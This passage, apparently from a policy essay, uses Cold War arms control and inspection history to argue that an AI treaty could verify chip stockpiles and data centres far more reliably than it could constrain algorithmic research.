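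The United States and the Soviet Union did much worse at limiting things they couldn't count. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could see, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to add thousands of warheads. Better software could weaken a limit on chips in much the same way. The Soviet Union also joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme for nearly two decades. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before 1991 at sites that inspectors did not visit. AI chips can be counted, as missiles can, but AI research is more like biology, where a small team can do dangerous work in an ordinary building.

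A treaty could probably control large collections of chips, but it would be much less reliable at controlling research. Better tools would improve the odds. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND recommends the United States start now on building technology to verify possible agreements.

The other obstacle is time, since the 1987 treaty took about six years to negotiate. The fastest precedent is the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. After years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in under two weeks by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on how to inspect them. The United States and China might agree quite quickly to limit the largest data centres and to report the biggest training runs. But such a deal would leave out research on better algorithms, which is what would drive a software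 intelligence explosion.
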